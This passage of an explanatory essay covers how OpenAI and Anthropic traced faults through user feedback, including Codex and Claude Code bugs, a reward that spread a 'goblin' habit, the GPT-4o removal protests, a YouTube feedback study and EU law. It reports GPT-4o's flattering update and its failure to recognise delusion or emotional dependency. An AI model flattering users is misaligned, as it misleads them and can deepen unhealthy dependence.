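A complaint is more useful when the company can link it to the conditions in which it arose. During its investigation, OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command so that users could label a result as good, bad or a bug and add a comment. Engineers could then trace a reported conversation to the machine that had produced it. Tibo writes that, with the new tools and more reports, the team sorted through more than 100 issues a day.

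A fault on one type of machine may barely change the overall complaint rate, just as an error in drug-dose answers may barely change overall approval. Counting complaints by machine type makes the fault easier to see, but only if there are enough reports from each type, so the Codex team wanted more feedback as well as better labels.

The team also looked for evidence that didn't depend on complaints. It used statistical models to test whether people were less likely to keep using Codex on particular hardware, software versions or subscription plans. People seemed slightly less likely to keep using it on older machines, and direct tests of the hardware supported this finding, so OpenAI stopped using those machines. Retention data alone would have been weak evidence, because people stop using a coding assistant for many reasons, including finishing a project.

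Another method is to have staff use exactly what customers use. Anthropic's engineers missed the forgetfulness bug partly because two unrelated experiments hid or complicated it in the versions they were testing. OpenAI moved all employees to the public setup during the Codex investigation, and Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

Engineers can also look for the cause of a problem by changing one thing at a time. Anthropic removed lines from its system prompt one by one to find the harmful instruction. The Codex team ran the same tests on successive versions of its software and ruled out several possible causes, including web search and recent changes to the prompt. The team also found two stray line breaks in the text that Codex sent to the model, but concluded they were harmless.

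Independent tests of Claude gave mixed results, but they measured different things. According to Nolan, the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security company, found that Anthropic's newest model introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for an older model. The three changes did not affect Anthropic's direct service for developers, which gives access to the model without Claude Code, so a test through that service could have looked normal while Claude Code was faulty.

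Sometimes a complaint leads engineers to a different fault from the one users described. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed some strange metaphors asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

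ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that its optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI's reward for teaching this personality tended to favour answers with such words, and later training had spread the habit to other answers. In March 2026, the company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

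Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have been a poor way to detect this fault, because a single mention of a goblin in an answer can be charming. The investigators had to count words across many conversations to see the pattern, and they knew which words to count only because someone had pointed them out.

### Why repairs took days or months

The table shows how long six of the faults lasted. The GPT-4o figure runs from the start of the release to the end of the withdrawal.

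| Fault | Duration | What the company's checks showed | What led to the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | About 5 days | Good evaluations, and test users liked it | Early usage and user feedback |
| Longer-lasting Claude bug, 2025 | 30 days | Not given in the incident log | Detailed user reports |
| Lower effort in Claude Code | 34 days | Slightly lower intelligence, much less delay | Repeated complaints |
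| Forgetfulness in Claude Code | 15 days | Internal use and evaluations didn't reproduce it | User reports and a search for the cause |
| Word limit in Claude Code | 4 days | No harm in the first tests | Broader tests during the investigation |
| Deleted settings in Codex | 100 days | The October investigation missed it | One user's diagnosis |

OpenAI could act quickly on GPT-4o because it could restore an earlier version without knowing which part of the update had caused the flattery. For the forgetfulness bug and the deleted settings, nobody knew what to undo until someone had found the cause.

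Anthropic knew when it lowered the effort setting and could have reversed the change at any time. It waited 34 days because it thought the new setting suited most users. Better detection would have done little to shorten that period, since the dispute was about how much delay people would accept for a better answer.

These cases are also a selective sample, because companies are more likely to explain a fault after a public outcry and can't describe faults that nobody has found. The table shows that complaints can lead to repairs, but not how often they do.

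### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. The next day, after complaints on Reddit and elsewhere, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) records the reversal. By 12 August all paying users could select GPT-4o again.

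GPT-4o lasted another six months. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said that some subscribers had wanted more time to change how they worked and had preferred the model's warmth, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over tone. A petition to keep GPT-4o had 21,900 signatures that February, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal. The model remained available to developers who built their own products on it.

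One reading is that a small, vocal group drove a change to a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI reversed its decision within about a day, too quickly to survey users at random, and judging by its own later figure, very few people wanted the model enough to keep selecting it. On this view, the company should have measured demand rather than the volume of complaints.

The other reading is that a small group had much more to lose than everyone else had to gain. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the protests, found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model, such as companionship, and 13% described practical dependence on it. About a third expressed at least one of the two. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building work routines around it.

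Many users objected to how OpenAI had treated them as well as to losing GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Of these, 15% concerned experiences with GPT-4o and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and users' trust in the company. Longer notice could have addressed part of the complaint about treatment, even if OpenAI had still removed the model.

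The 0.1% figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't state the base for the percentage, and only paying users could choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By April 2026 the service had about 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. If the figure meant 0.1% of weekly users, it would represent 900,000 people a day, or nearly 2% of subscribers. The number would be smaller if OpenAI had counted only the people who used ChatGPT on a given day. Either way, the figure leaves out people who had already switched to another company's product, and it doesn't measure how much the remaining users needed the model.

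The August decision to restore GPT-4o as an option barely affected other users, who could keep using GPT-5, so it is easier to defend than a change to everyone's default would have been. But the protesters' strong feelings didn't show that the model was good for them. Shortly before the removal, OpenAI had admitted in a post that Willison quotes that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some people's attachment to the model may have been part of the harm, although removing the model overnight could also have hurt them.

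OpenAI in effect used two aggregation rules, responding to the intensity of complaints in August and counting users in January. Altman had promised plenty of notice before any later removal, and OpenAI gave 15 days.

### Does a downvote help the person who casts it?

Someone who clicks thumbs-down may want to stop getting answers like that one. The best experiment on whether such feedback works was done on YouTube. For the Mozilla Foundation report *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos.

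The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups. Depending on the group, clicking the button sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested", a request to remove the video from the viewing history, or a request not to recommend the channel. In the control group it sent nothing, and another group never saw the button. Research assistants then reviewed 44,434 pairs of videos to judge whether YouTube's later recommendations were too similar to videos that volunteers had rejected. The team trained a model to estimate the similarity of the remaining pairs, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*.

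Mozilla reported that disliking a YouTube video prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations, compared with a control group whose clicks sent YouTube no feedback. Clicking "not interested" prevented 11%, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, and asking YouTube not to recommend the channel prevented 43%. In the control group, about 2.3% of later recommendations, or 23 in 1,000, were too similar to a rejected video. A dislike would reduce those 23 to about 20, and a request to block the channel would reduce them to about 13. These totals are only illustrative, because the researchers measured the percentages prevented on pairs of videos with a higher risk of similarity.

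The most specific request worked best, which makes sense because a dislike might mean that the viewer is tired of the subject or just that this video was bad. The study counted any later video on a similar theme as a failure, even weeks afterwards, though Mozilla acknowledges that one click perhaps shouldn't block a topic permanently. Viewers may also have watched similar videos after rejecting one. These objections to the measure are weaker for channel requests, after which a viewer might reasonably expect no recommendations from the rejected channel. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that channel requests cut those recommendations from 0.4% to 0.1% of the total.

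Making the button easier to use seemed to bring in more feedback. People who saw it gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people clicked far more than others. When the researchers excluded anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23, and the difference became significant. More clicks would help YouTube learn about its users, but viewers may reasonably stop clicking if it has little effect.

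The experiment ended in June 2022, and YouTube may have changed its system since. A chatbot differs from a video feed because users can type what they want changed and often see the result in the next answer. A thumbs-down may have no immediate effect. In its first account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it planned to let users give real-time feedback that would directly influence their conversations. A company could test the effect of thumbs-downs much as Mozilla did, by ignoring those from a random half of users and checking whether the other half got better answers.

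### Published triggers and legal duties

In their accounts of these cases, OpenAI and Anthropic don't state a number of downvotes or complaints that triggers an investigation, a rerun or a rollback. The Codex team began its work because it felt it didn't understand the complaints well enough. OpenAI gave its 0.1% usage figure for GPT-4o when it announced the removal, and had not published a cut-off beforehand. X, by contrast, publishes the score a Community Note needs and the rules that limit AI writers.

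Companies have good reasons not to publish the exact number of negative ratings that triggers a fix. An organised group would know how many votes it needed, and no single number would suit complaints as different as a dangerous drug dose and an irritating metaphor. But without any published commitment, users can't tell whether a company has overlooked their complaints or considered and rejected them. A company could keep its thresholds secret and still publish how many reports it investigates, how long this takes and how many lead to a change.

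Under European Union law, whether a provider must act depends on the kind of problem rather than the number of complaints. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them in use and to correct, withdraw or disable any system they have reason to think breaks the Act's rules. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. One user's complaint could reveal such an incident, but low ratings for tone would not by themselves require a report, however many there were.

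The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring companies to answer users. Services that host other people's content must let people report illegal material and must decide on those reports promptly and without arbitrariness. This clearly covers AI-generated posts on a social network, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot's private answers. In either case, it applies only to illegal content, not to answers that are merely wrong or flattering.
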